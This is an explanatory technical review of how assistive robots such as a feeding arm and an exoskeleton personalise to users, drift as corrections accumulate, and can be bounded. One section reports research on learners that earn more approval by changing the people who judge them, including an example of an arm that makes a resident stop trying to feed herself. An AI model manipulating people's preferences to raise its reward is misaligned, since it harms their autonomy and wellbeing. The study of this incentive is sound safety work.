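The training method affects the robot's estimates for new people. In the reaching task, the estimates for the training people should form a ring with a gap, and those for new people should fall in the gap. PALM's estimates for new people fell partly in the gap, and tuning filled in more of it. He and colleagues also trained an encoder to reproduce labels they had assigned to each training person. This method did not recover the ring, and in the itch-scratching task it failed to place new people near the training people they most resembled.

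*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem among real users of CASPER, a system that infers which task a person is attempting and then takes over. CASPER often inferred the wrong task, and users had to override it until it predicted the right one. When the goal was missing from its library of skills, it kept guessing because it could not add a new goal. Those users could see the mistake and take control, but a resident with very little movement may be unable to do so.

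### Fine-tuning on a person's preferences

Fine-tuning can change the rule that an estimate leaves in place. One common method starts from comparisons. The person sees two robot movements, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and says which is better. The robot learns a reward model $R$, which scores movements so that the scores match the answers:

$$P(\sigma^1 \text{ preferred to } \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^0)} + e^{R(\sigma^1)}}$$

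If the person usually picks the slower approach, $R$ gives slower approaches higher scores. Further training then adjusts the policy to score highly under $R$.

In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this on a real feeding arm with eight people, whose average age was 28. Each participant compared ten pairs of movements by the arm itself and 190 more on video. Once the arm had been trained in simulation, each participant tried every version of it three times and rated each version from 1 to 5.

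Participants found the fine-tuned arm significantly more personal than the original but were no more satisfied with it. It might slow down for a cautious person, for instance, but then fail to bring the spoon close enough to the mouth. This is probably because the fine-tuning objective contained only the preferences and left out the separate task reward that had trained the original policy to reach the mouth. Most of the comparisons also came from video, where people may overlook a small gap between spoon and lips that would matter to them at a meal.

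The same team also simulated three scripted users, one neutral, one cautious and one impatient, who each supplied 5,000 comparisons, 25 times as many as a real participant. The original policy succeeded in 89% to 92% of feeding attempts, and preference fine-tuning lowered this by 14 to 21 percentage points. A policy that learned from the comparisons almost from scratch succeeded in only 39% to 42% of attempts, so starting from a competent policy saves a great deal of human effort, even though fine-tuning loses some of that competence.

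The team's own method, PbARL, leaves the task policy unchanged and puts a small network after it. In training, the task policy proposes ten actions in order of probability, and the small network returns a slightly altered version of each. Its loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rec}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pref}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dyn}}$$

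$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rec}}$ penalises altered actions that are far from the originals. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pref}}$ penalises them when their order is inconsistent with the person's reward model. The remaining terms keep the network's internal representation smooth and consistent with how actions move the arm. As published, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rec}}$ stays constant until the squared distance between the old and new action exceeds a margin, usually 1. Within that margin, the network can change the action to match the person's preferences without a penalty for departing from the original.

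In the feeding simulations, PbARL lowered success by 4 to 7 points but matched the scripted users' preferences better than fine-tuning did. The eight real participants rated it significantly higher than both other versions on satisfaction and personalisation. They had only three trials each, which is too few to tell whether they would still prefer it after a month. PbARL is also slow to prepare, because the network trains for millions of steps before the person can try it.

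PbARL preserves whatever the task policy already does, including its mistakes. When the resident who cannot lean sits still, nearly all the policy's likely actions withdraw the spoon, and a small change to any of them still withdraws it. Ordinary fine-tuning could remove this response if the comparisons included some bites completed for a motionless person, but it could also damage movements that were working well.

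Narrowing the robot's options can reduce the feedback it needs. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) describes a method that learns preferences only among plans that already meet the task's constraints. In an online study, 60 people judged the method's choices, such as which sauce to serve with fries, for a series of imaginary meals. After giving feedback on one meal, they significantly preferred its choices to those of a version that did not learn. Feedback on one meal is far less than 200 comparisons, although choosing a sauce is much easier than learning how to move a spoon.

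### A separate add-on or key for each person

When several residents share an arm, fine-tuning one set of weights for all of them lets each person's meals affect everyone else's. A separate add-on avoids this. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a widely used type of add-on for language models. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) writes the change to one layer for person $u$ as

$$D_u = s\,B_u A_u$$

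where $s$ is a scaling number and $A_u$ and $B_u$ are narrow matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. With matrices of rank 8, the add-on needs only 16,000 numbers. The original weights stay frozen, so staff can delete one resident's add-on without touching the others. But what the arm learns from one resident does not help the next, and a newcomer starts with the original policy.

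PRoP, from Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, stores several people's preferences in one network and gives each person a key, such as a password. An encoder turns the key $k$ into a list of multipliers $\delta_i(k)$, which rescale the values passing through layer $i$:

$$z_{i+1} = f\big(W_i\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta_i(k))\,z_i + b_i\big)$$

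Here $z_i$ is the layer's input (no longer the user estimate), $W_i$ and $b_i$ are its weights, and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. With the right key, the rescaled values produce the action that person prefers. If the robot has no key, it skips the multiplication.

The network has to learn to ignore wrong keys. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k' \in K'} \mathcal{L}(k', \text{that person's goal}) + \sum_{k \in K_1 \cup K_2} \mathcal{L}(k, \text{original goal})$$

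where $K'$ contains the real keys, $K_1$ contains wrong keys that closely resemble them, and $K_2$ contains random keys and the absence of a key. The researchers use samples because trying every wrong key is impractical. For eight-character passwords, they estimate that a single pass through the training would take more than 500 years.

LoRA keeps the original policy intact because it freezes the original weights. PRoP protects the policy less because training also changes the shared weights. Without a key, the robot should still behave much as it did originally, but only because the loss penalises departures from that behaviour. Adding a person requires retraining the shared network, so a supervisor would need to recheck how the robot behaves with everyone, including people who never gave it a key.

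The network can also handle only a limited number of users. In a test on recognising handwritten digits, where each simulated user wanted a different set of labels, performance held up to about 16 users and then declined steadily. Christie and colleagues also had a robot arm assemble sandwiches for 12 people, using each person's password to determine their order. PRoP matched orders to passwords better on average than two alternatives, but the advantage was not statistically significant against both. It also revealed fewer people's orders to users with other passwords, and this difference was statistically significant against one alternative.

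Returning to the original policy is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it may be bad for the person being fed. If a carer mistypes the password of the resident who cannot lean, the arm goes back to withdrawing the spoon after three seconds.

### Keeping a written memory

If a resident or carer can describe the need, the arm may need no further training. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) built a feeding arm whose skills are behaviour trees, explicit sequences of steps and conditions with adjustable settings. A language model turns a plain-language request into an edit to a tree. It can make only certain kinds of edit, and software checks each one for safety.

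Two people with disabilities, both co-authors of the paper, each ate three meals at home with the arm. One has multiple sclerosis and prefers to lean forward for a bite. The other has a spinal cord injury and very little head movement, and needs the arm to place food inside the mouth. For meals with company, this person created a signal, holding the mouth open for a long time, because talking would set off a shorter one. Both users completed their meals with few interventions from the researchers. Both had worked with the team since 2022, so a new user would probably need more help.

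The team had also interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. Some said their preferred way of controlling the arm would change with their energy during the day and their condition over the years. Stored instructions can therefore go out of date, and a robot that relies on them may not detect this.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PAHF for adapting to one person. Before acting, the system checks its notes about the person and asks a question if they do not settle what to do. If the person corrects it after it acts, a language model picks out what is worth remembering and finds the most similar existing note. It rewrites that note if the two are close enough, and otherwise adds a new one. In the paper's example, a woman first asks for Coke, later says she wants tea when she is sleepy, and later still switches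 from tea to coffee. The system can learn the first preference by asking beforehand, but it learns the later ones only through corrections, because by then its notes seem sufficient and it does not ask.

The researchers tested this with 40 simulated people and written household tasks, such as choosing which object to bring. After a learning period, they tested the system with only its notes to rely on. They then changed the people's preferences and repeated the learning period and the test.

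| Version | Correct before the change | Correct after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| PAHF (questions and corrections) | 70.5% | 68.8% |

When the system used only questions, it ended up performing worse than with no memory at all. It rarely asked about preferences that had changed, because its old notes left no apparent doubt. In the final test, PAHF performed almost the same as the version that used only corrections. The questions mainly prevented early mistakes, which matter when a robot might feed someone food they don't want.

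Liang and colleagues also give a bound on the expected number of mistakes over $T$ requests:

$$O(K + \gamma T m^{-k})$$

$K$ is the number of times the person's preferences change, $\gamma$ is the share of requests that are ambiguous, and $k$ is the number of questions the system may ask about each ambiguous request, each with $m$ equally informative answers. With four possible answers, each extra question divides the part of the bound due to ambiguous requests by four. The proof assumes that one correction after each change repairs the memory completely. In the experiment, PAHF still got nearly a third of the final choices wrong, so real notes fall well short of that assumption.

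Rewriting a note also loses information that may become useful again. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a home robot that stores only preferences the person clearly means to last, which keeps one day's whim out of the profile. But the robot replaces an old preference with the newest value, so it has no record of what the person used to want. *HabitusMem* (2026), which deals with language-model assistants, instead marks a withdrawn preference as withdrawn. If the same preference later appears in different words, the assistant can recognise it and leave it out.

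Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated homes in which one person fell ill, recovered and fell ill again. The robot had to find objects and did not know about the illness. With a language-model memory made of summary notes, the share of searches in which the robot looked in the right room first fell by 51 percentage points on the first day of the first illness and by 48 on the first day of the second. With a simple list of every room where the robot had seen each object, it fell by 59 points the first time and only 31 the second. The comparison covers just three households, but the notes suggest an explanation. In a larger run, hundreds of notes recorded where objects had gone during the illness, but none mentioned that anyone was ill. Keeping the raw sightings took less than 75 kilobytes a day. For the feeding arm,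 dated records of each meal could preserve what worked during a resident's last bad week, even if the notes now describe a good one.

Notes cannot teach the robot a movement it has never learned. The system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) uses stored notes to plan tasks but does not let them directly influence low-level control. *Bring My Cup!* (2025) makes the same division for personal objects, using visual prompts to direct an unchanged policy to one person's belongings. In a simulated task of picking up a person's pen holder, the robot moved the right object in 89.2% of attempts but completed the task in only 60.3%. Without the prompts, it completed the task in 8.5%. The prompts removed most of the failures, and those that remained depended largely on how well the policy could grasp the object.

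### Matching the method to the resident

Some differences between users can be handled with a single setting. *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors and one general model to decide when to offer a bite, and each user chooses a threshold that makes the arm more or less assertive. That would suit a resident who wants more time between bites, but it would not help someone whose hunger the sensors do not detect.

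A robot can also combine methods. In *COOPERA* (2025), Ma, Lu and colleagues had a simulated home robot keep a written profile of each person and fine-tune the models that chose how to help. This combination improved more over several days than prompting or fine-tuning alone. Without the inferred traits, success with one person in one home barely fell, from 0.505 to 0.481, but it fell from 0.439 to 0.239 when three people took turns. A profile may therefore help most on a shared ward. Even with earlier experience, the robot had less success with a new person than in a new home. Experience with three people raised success with a fourth from 0.258 to 0.343, while experience in other homes raised success in a new home from 0.269 to 0.465.

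For the resident who cannot lean, a written instruction is the best place to start if the arm can already detect an open mouth and place food inside it. A carer can enter the instruction before the first meal, and others can read it later. If the arm can't make that movement, the maker has to train it to do so, preferably in a separate add-on that leaves the other residents' policy unchanged. The arm can still use a user estimate to adjust its pace within each meal. Whichever methods the maker combines, it should limit how far adaptation can change the arm's behaviour.

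| Method | When it suits the feeding arm | Data and speed | Likely failure with an unfamiliar resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| User estimate, weights fixed | The resident differs in ways the training group covered, such as pace | Recent movements; seconds | Treats stillness as a sign of having finished |
| Fine-tuning | The resident needs a movement the arm lacks, and staff can retest it | Hundreds of comparisons or new recordings; training between meals | Loses part of the task, such as reaching the mouth |
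| Add-on or key for each person | Several residents share the arm and have different, lasting needs | Separate data for each resident; slow to train, quick to load | A newcomer or a wrong key gets the original policy, which withdraws the spoon |
| Written memory | Someone can state the need, and the arm already has the movement | One request or correction; can apply from the next bite | Misses needs that nobody states, or follows an outdated note |

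## How behaviour drifts as corrections accumulate

Suppose the resident who cannot lean now has an arm that completes the bite when their mouth opens. The arm keeps learning from every meal, and after a few months it may behave in a way nobody chose, for four main reasons. Learning from new data overwrites skills the robot learned earlier. Many corrections include part of the robot's own action, so the data meant to remove a mistake still contain some of it. People change, which makes old data wrong. People also adjust to the robot, which makes its behaviour seem correct in the data it records.

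### New data overwrite old skills

A neural network uses the same weights in many situations. If a feeding arm serves only soup for a week and updates its network every night, each update reduces its error on soup. The updates include no rice meals, so they can also change the weights that handled rice and make the arm worse at serving it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A replay buffer counters it by including data from earlier rice meals in each update.

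*Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Gait Feature-Aware Experience Replay* (Song and Kang, 2026) measured the effect on people wearing a powered hip exoskeleton. The device estimates what percentage of each stride the wearer has completed and times its push accordingly. The network that makes this estimate had been trained on 15 hours of walking by 11 able-bodied people. During use, the exoskeleton retrained the network's last layer every few steps.

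Nine able-bodied volunteers imitated the walk of someone weakened on one side by a stroke. A brace stiffened the right knee, and a metronome made their steps uneven. They first walked on a treadmill for 30 seconds in each of six conditions, which combined two speeds with level, uphill and downhill slopes. They then walked on the level at one speed for five minutes, while the exoskeleton made dozens of updates from that condition alone, and returned to the other five conditions for ten seconds each. They repeated the five-minute walk and the return at the other speed, and completed the protocol both with and without replay.

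When the volunteers returned to the earlier conditions, the error in the estimated stride position averaged 8.0% without replay and 4.9% with it. The error in the commanded torque was 1.18 newton-metres without replay and 0.84 with it. The benefit was clearest when the speed had changed, and the difference was not statistically significant when only the slope had changed. Some of the gap probably arose before the long walk, because the stride position error was already 1.7 percentage points lower with replay when the volunteers first tried the six conditions.

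The buffer sorts samples of walking by the shape of the hip movement and the length of the stride, and keeps one recent sample of each kind, so nobody has to label the walking as slow or uphill. At each update, the exoskeleton replays up to four samples, chosen from those the current estimator handles worst. But in a smaller experiment with three people and ten minutes of steady walking, buffers that kept a random selection of past samples reduced the errors about as well. The sorted buffer still held 86% of the samples from the other conditions, while the random ones held about a quarter.

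Drawing a quarter of the replayed samples from the other conditions was apparently enough to prevent forgetting, and in an offline simulation even 3% was enough. The sorted buffer's advantage appeared when Song and Kang looped each ten-minute recording to simulate three hours of walking. The torque error stayed at 0.86 newton-metres with the sorted buffer but rose to about 1.3 with the random ones. The three-hour simulation is closer to the experience of someone who walks on level floors all day and climbs a ramp in the evening.

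None of the volunteers had had a stroke, and three had also supplied normal walking data for the original estimator. The exoskeleton used force sensors in the treadmill to detect each heel strike, and the experimenters told it the slope so that it could choose a torque profile. The torque error measures departure from that preset profile, so it does not show whether anyone walked better.

### A nudge records part of the robot's own action

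Replay can preserve a correct record, but some records are partly wrong from the start. In a *takeover*, the person replaces the robot's action, as when a carer switches the feeding arm to manual control and steers the spoon to the lips. In a *nudge*, the person shifts the action only part of the way towards what they want. The carer pushes the spoon while the motors keep driving it along the planned path, so the log records a movement somewhere between the robot's plan and the carer's intention.

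Let $a_k$ be the robot's action in some situation after $k$ updates, $h$ the action the person wants, and $s$ the strength of the correction, between 0 and 1. The log records

$$y_k = (1-s)\,a_k + s\,h.$$

A takeover has $s = 1$, so the log records exactly what the person wants. If the next update reproduces the recorded action exactly, then $a_{k+1} = y_k$. Subtracting $h$ from both sides gives

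$$a_{k+1} - h = (1-s)(a_k - h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_k - h = (1-s)^k (a_0 - h).$$

Each round of correction multiplies what remains of the old habit by $1-s$, where $s$ is the strength of the correction. Suppose the arm stops the spoon 10 cm from the lips of a resident who needs it to come all the way, and the carer's nudges have strength 0.3. The first correction leaves 7 cm, the second 4.9 cm, and the fifth 1.7 cm, or 17% of the original error, whereas a single takeover would remove all of it.

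A supervisor can also misread the log. The first entry shows a human correction to 7 cm, which looks like a preference for 7 cm. If the robot stored its own planned action too, the supervisor could calculate what the carer wanted as $h = (y_k - (1-s)a_k)/s$. But $s$ depends on how hard the carer pushed and how far the motors gave way. Dividing by $s = 0.3$ also more than triples any error in the recorded position.

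With two people, the habit may never disappear. Suppose one wants the action to be 0, the other wants 1, and they take turns correcting the robot. Let $L$ be the action after an update from the first person's correction and $H$ the action after an update from the second's. In the long run,

$$L = (1-s)H, \qquad H = (1-s)L + s,$$

which gives $H = 1/(2-s)$ and $L = (1-s)/(2-s)$. At $s = 0.3$ the robot swings between 0.41 and 0.59 and suits neither person. The one who wants 0 starts every turn with 0.59, which is closer to what the other person wants.

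Stronger corrections make the robot's behaviour swing more widely between the two users. With takeovers, each person starts with exactly the behaviour the other wanted. Gentler corrections bring the behaviour each person starts with closer to 0.5, which is still wrong for both. To suit both, the robot has to identify who is using it, for example through a separate add-on for each person. The average stays at 0.5 throughout, so an alarm for slow changes in the average would not go off.

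These results are idealised. They assume that each update fits the latest correction perfectly and ignores older data, that $s$ never changes, and that the person corrects the robot every time. Replay breaks the second assumption. Suppose a share $q$ of each training batch shows the original action $a_0$, the rest shows the latest correction, and the update minimises the squared error. The new action is then the weighted average of the two, and repeated corrections leave a permanent error of

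$$a_\infty - h = \frac{q}{1-(1-q)(1-s)}\,(a_0 - h).$$

Replaying the original demonstrations preserves the robot's bad habit along with its old skills. With $q = 0.25$, the share of original demonstrations in Pathak and Krishna's simulation, and $s = 0.3$, 53% of the error is permanent, so the spoon always stops at least 5.3 cm short. With takeovers, it would stop 2.5 cm short.

A real network may do better than the formula predicts if it can distinguish the new situation from the old one, such as an open mouth from a closed one, or worse if each update is too short to fit the correction. The formula only shows why one person's habits might last in a policy, so a maker has to measure how long they last.

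### People change

Even a perfect record of what someone wanted can become outdated. *Human Centric Embodied Intelligence for Soft Wearable Robotics* (Natividad and Yeow, 2026), a review of robots made of textiles and other soft materials, describes wearers who learn, tire and express preferences over days and weeks. Its argument is conceptual and does not estimate how fast any of this happens.

How the arm should adapt depends on how quickly the resident changes. A resident may eat quickly at breakfast and slowly at dinner, when tired. If the arm fine-tunes its weights on dinner, it may be too slow the next morning. A user estimate based on the last few bites could follow the tiredness without changing the weights. Recovery from a stroke takes longer and may justify a lasting change to the policy. A resident can also change their mind overnight, for instance by deciding to try holding the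 spoon again, and then months of consistent data support the wrong behaviour.

Sometimes the robot's own success makes its data outdated. *Lifelong Personalization via Gaussian Process Modeling for Long-Term HRI* studies this with simulated students and a tutoring agent designed for a social robot. The agent plays rhyming and spelling games, estimates which words a student knows, and picks words to teach. If a student gets a word wrong and then learns it from the lesson, the wrong answer stays in the data and lowers the estimate of what the student knows. The estimates became less accurate in simulations where lessons could change what the students knew.

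When the agent could delete or down-weight observations that its lessons had probably made outdated, it recovered the lost accuracy, and the simulated students learned about 50% more words. Identifying outdated observations is easier for a tutor, which has a record of the words it has taught, than for the feeding arm, which has no record of when a resident's neck became weaker.

This remedy conflicts with replay, the remedy for forgetting. The tutor deletes old data because the student has moved on, whereas replay keeps them in case the situation returns. Song and Kang's buffer replaces a stored sample when the wearer walks in a similar way again, which keeps its data on familiar conditions up to date. But if a stroke patient recovers, samples of the earlier limp may stay in the buffer because new strides are too different to replace them. The exoskeleton might then replay those samples often,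 because it chooses ones that the current estimator handles badly. Song and Kang could not test this because their volunteers imitated the same impairment throughout.

### People adjust to the robot

People change partly in response to the robot. Suppose an exoskeleton pushes slightly too early, and the wearer shortens each stride to avoid working against it. The early push is well timed for the short strides in the next recording, so the update keeps it, and the wearer has even less reason to take a longer stride. The timing error keeps falling, although the person may be walking less comfortably than before. When the feeding arm withdrew from a motionless resident, it also produced data that matched its prediction, but without changing the resident's behaviour.

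Natividad and Yeow treat mutual adaptation between wearer and robot as a basic feature of wearable robots, and say that the wearer must be able to understand and override the assistance. A wearer who can't easily override it can only adjust their body, and this adjustment will look like cooperation in the log.

The best evidence on how people respond to a robot that keeps learning comes from object recognition. In *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2024), a University of Waterloo study, 60 students taught a mobile robot the names of 25 household objects over five sessions. In each session, a student placed five new objects on a table, typed a name for each, and saved as many pictures as they liked. They then asked the robot to point to objects from that session or earlier sessions.

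Each student worked with one of three versions of the robot. The first trained only on the current session's objects. The second retrained on all the pictures it had stored. The third kept a separate set of typical image features for each object, so that new objects would not overwrite old ones.

| Version | Correct in session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects only | 52% | 29% | 22% | 26% |
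| Retraining on everything | 59% | 61% | 48% | 51% |
| Separate features for each object | 53% | 54% | 54% | 55% |

The version that trained only on new objects forgot badly, as expected. The other two did much better but were right only about half the time. In earlier tests on data that researchers had collected carefully, both had reached about 90% accuracy after learning 22 objects. Ayub and colleagues attribute the gap to the freedom people had in teaching. The students also chose which objects to test, so the figures are not directly comparable.

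Real data are harder because people label objects inconsistently. The 60 students gave the banana five names and the honey 18. Sixteen of them used one name for at least two objects, such as "cup" for a green cup in one session and a red cup in the next. One student named the glue "Tom", forgot, and had to ask the robot to find Tom. A robot that treats every label as equally reliable will learn these inconsistencies.

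Students responded mostly to the robot's recent mistakes. More than half retaught at least one object from the current session after the robot got it wrong. Only 11 of the 60 ever retaught an object from an earlier session, and they did so in 18 of the 300 sessions. The number of pictures per object rose from 4.2 in session 2 to about five in later sessions. Among students whose robot trained only on new objects, those with programming experience saved far more pictures per object than the others in the last two sessions (11.5 against 3.1 in the final session). Programming experience made no significant difference to accuracy across the study.

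A maker therefore cannot count on users to repair old skills. A lack of corrections is also not good evidence that users are satisfied. One student whose robot forgot objects was unsure whether the robot or the teaching was at fault, and users who blame themselves may stop correcting the robot. But the participants were all students in a laboratory, and the robot only recognised and pointed at things. People who depend on a robot for meals may correct it more persistently, or may be less able to correct it.

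### When many robots share one policy

So far each robot has learned from the few people around it. Makers can instead pool data from many robots, update one shared policy and send it to all of them. Each new customer then widens the training group, so a robot might learn from residents elsewhere who also cannot lean. Pooling also carries one household's habits into others, as might happen with NEO.

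Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single policy on the combined experience of 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. In four hours the robots collected about 60 hours of experience, including stretches where a human operator stepped in, and they received a new version of the policy after every 50 training steps. The average score over eight tasks rose from 0.88 to 0.95 after this shared training. The score for groceries is the share of successful attempts, while the score for the longer tasks gives partial credit for each step.

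The method learns from whether an attempt succeeded as well as from what people did. A comparison method that relied more on imitating human corrections averaged 0.73 on the longer tasks, against 0.91 for the new method. At making tea, the comparison method scored 0.60, slightly below the 0.64 of a policy trained only on demonstrations. Wang and colleagues suggest that inconsistent human corrections were a likely reason. Households might also disagree about what counts as success, which these operators agreed on.

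*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses no corrections at this stage of learning. Up to 96 robots repeat a task, operators mark each attempt as a success or failure, and the policy learns to imitate the fleet's successful actions. After a failure, the system searches for successful runs that contain similar moments and trains on those moments more often. On a phone-packing task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on two robots that had supplied no training data.

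Results on those held-out robots show that the skill carries over between machines, but the tests involved no held-out people, households or individual preferences. With a feeding arm, the search for similar successes could reinforce a mistake. Suppose the arm withdraws the spoon from the hungry resident who cannot lean, and a carer marks the meal as a failure. The most similar successful moments may come from residents who sat still because they had finished. The system would then train the arm further to withdraw the spoon.

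Pooling also gives the most influence to whoever supplies the most data. Suppose a shared policy cannot tell households apart, and each update minimises the squared error over one day's corrections. The policy then settles on the average correction. If 99 households correct their robot once a day and one does so 40 times, that household supplies 40 of the 139 corrections and has 29% of the weight in the average. The maker can limit this by weighting households equally. But if only one household has a resident who cannot lean, it would then have 1% of the weight, so that resident would still need a separate add-on.

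### When changing the person pays

The fitting methods described so far may change people by accident. A robot that learns from approval could also have an incentive to change them, because it can earn more approval by serving them better or by making them easier to please.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such changes can be good, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions. But a learner may improve its score by causing a change its designers did not want. One safeguard is to train it only on immediate results, so that it gains nothing from changing people to improve later results.

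Krueger and colleagues found that this safeguard, training only on immediate reward, can fail. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. One earns half a point more immediately but loses a full point on the next turn. A learner that counts only immediate reward should choose that action, and simple learners did. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. These learners often chose the other action, which earns more overall, although each was still trained on immediate reward. The safeguard also failed with Q-learning, a standard method, in three of five runs where no learners were replaced.

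In a simulated news recommender, the same selection process made predictions more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in simple tests but did not work well in the recommender. A robot maker might introduce a similar selection process by trying several update rules in different homes and keeping the one with the best ratings after a month. This could favour a rule that changes people, even if every nightly update uses only that day's data.

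Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the incentive formally. Let $\theta_t$ be everything about the person at time $t$ that affects how they judge the robot, such as their wishes and beliefs. If the robot maximises approval as people give it, its objective is

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the robot's action, and $R_{\theta_t}$ the judgement of the person as they are at that moment. The action can affect $\theta_{t+1}$, so the robot can influence the person who will judge it next.

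Suppose a resident wants to keep trying to lift the spoon and gives the arm 2 points for every meal at which it waits. Feeding the resident straight away loses the arm 5 points at each of the first ten meals. After that the resident gives up trying, comes to prefer being fed, and gives 4 points a meal. Over $n$ meals, for $n$ above ten, waiting earns $2n$ points and feeding earns $4n - 90$. Feeding earns more after 45 meals, or 15 days at three meals a day. An arm that plans one day ahead would wait, while one that plans a month ahead would feed the resident from the start. The resident might also lose strength.

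Judging every action by the person's initial wishes removes this reward for changing them. But the objective becomes $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$, so the robot keeps acting on those wishes even after the person's wishes change. If the resident later becomes too weak to lift the spoon and asks to be fed, the arm still scores best by waiting. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count as a person changes. Each one either can reward undesirable influence or is so cautious that, in many settings, the best available action is to do nothing. Planning over a shorter period reduces some incentives to influence people but can create others.

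The argument applies to robots that optimise approval over time, or whose makers select them for it. It applies less directly to an arm that only copies corrections, since copying doesn't reward it for getting easier corrections. The evidence is mathematics, very simple learning problems and a simulated recommender. Neither paper tested a robot, and the Waterloo students' extra pictures show only that people change how they teach. To test for the effect, makers would have to track people's abilities and wishes as well as their ratings, because a resident who has stopped trying to lift the spoon may rate the arm more highly than before.

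## Setting limits on what adaptation can change

The feeding arm's maker can decide in advance how far corrections may change the arm, even though it cannot predict which corrections the arm will receive over months of meals. The maker can let the arm adjust only a few settings, or change only a little each day. It can also hold back any update that fails a set of tests, or add a separate program that checks each command before the motors carry it out. Checking each command is the strongest limit because it applies whatever the arm has learned.

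### A short list of settings with ranges

Each setting $p_i$ on the list has a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $u_i$. When learning proposes a change $\Delta_i$, the robot applies

$$p_i \leftarrow \min\big(u_i,\ \max(l_i,\ p_i+\Delta_i)\big).$$

If the arm is allowed to wait between 3 and 30 seconds before withdrawing the spoon, and corrections push the setting towards 40, the setting stops at 30. The policy's weights remain as the maker tested them.

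Current wearable robots do roughly this. In their review, Natividad and Yeow report that personalisation today adjusts a small, bounded set of parameters. They consider open-ended online retraining still impractical, though this is an expert judgement rather than a measured result. Wearers tolerate only a few minutes of data collection, retraining can erase what already worked, and trial and error is dangerous when the machine is applying force to someone's leg. Designers instead often search a few assistance settings for the combination that best improves a physical measure, such as the energy a person uses to walk. Even Song and Kang's exoskeleton, which did retrain during use, changed only the last layer of its network.

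Ranges suit quantities with a physical meaning, such as time or distance. An approver learns much less from ranges on network weights, because small changes to many weights can alter an action completely.

Settings that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An arm moving at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $b$ travels $v^2/2b$ after the brakes engage. With $b = 50$ cm/s², that is 2.25 cm at 15 cm/s and 0.25 cm at 5 cm/s. An arm that may move at 15 cm/s and may also pass within 1 cm of the lips should therefore never do both at once. Five settings have 32 combinations of minimum and maximum values, few enough to test them all, although the worst combination may involve intermediate values.

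### The people a range leaves out

A robot cannot serve a person well if their needs lie outside the permitted range, however often they correct it. The number of people affected depends on how the maker chose the range.

Take a maker who sets each range to span the values that suited $n$ people in the training group. A new person from the same population is equally likely to hold any rank among the $n+1$, and the lowest and highest ranks fall outside the range. The chance of falling outside is therefore $2/(n+1)$, or 22% for eight people. With $m$ unrelated settings, the chance that at least one range fails to fit is

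$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^m.$$

For eight people and five settings, this is 72%, and for 80 people it is 12%. A resident who cannot lean comes from a different population than the eight, so even 72% is too optimistic for that resident.

Many of these misfits would be harmless. Someone who would like the arm to wait 31 seconds will manage with 30, but someone who needs a minute to open their mouth will miss every bite. The maker can extend the ranges beyond what the eight people needed, which means testing more combinations, or let a therapist unlock a wider range for one resident.

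### Caps on how fast behaviour changes

A range limits the values a setting can take, while a cap limits how quickly it can change, which gives staff time to notice. If the waiting time can change by at most one second a day, going from 3 seconds to 30 takes at least 27 days. A cap without a range only slows drift, since $n$ sessions with a cap of $c$ still allow a total change of $nc$.

When adaptation changes the policy's weights, the maker can cap the change in actions instead. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the last version that staff approved and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ a set of recorded situations. The robot accepts a new policy only if

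$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}(x_i)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert \le c.$$

Comparing each new policy with the approved version, rather than with yesterday's, stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. But a large change in a rare situation may barely affect the average. If choking makes up 1% of the recorded situations and the new policy moves the spoon 10 cm further whenever the user chokes, the average rises by only 0.1 cm. The maker should therefore also limit the change in any single situation.

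Caps also delay improvements. A new resident who needs the arm to wait 20 seconds would spend 17 days with an arm that doesn't wait long enough. The cap should apply only to changes the robot makes by itself, so a carer can set the 20-second wait before the first meal.

### Tests that an update must pass

A robot with an update gate trains a candidate policy but keeps using the old one until the candidate passes. The gate can use a probe test, a fixed set of situations run after every update. Each test needs a fixed pass mark, because if the gate compares each candidate only with its predecessor and tolerates a loss of two percentage points, the score can fall by 20 points over ten updates.

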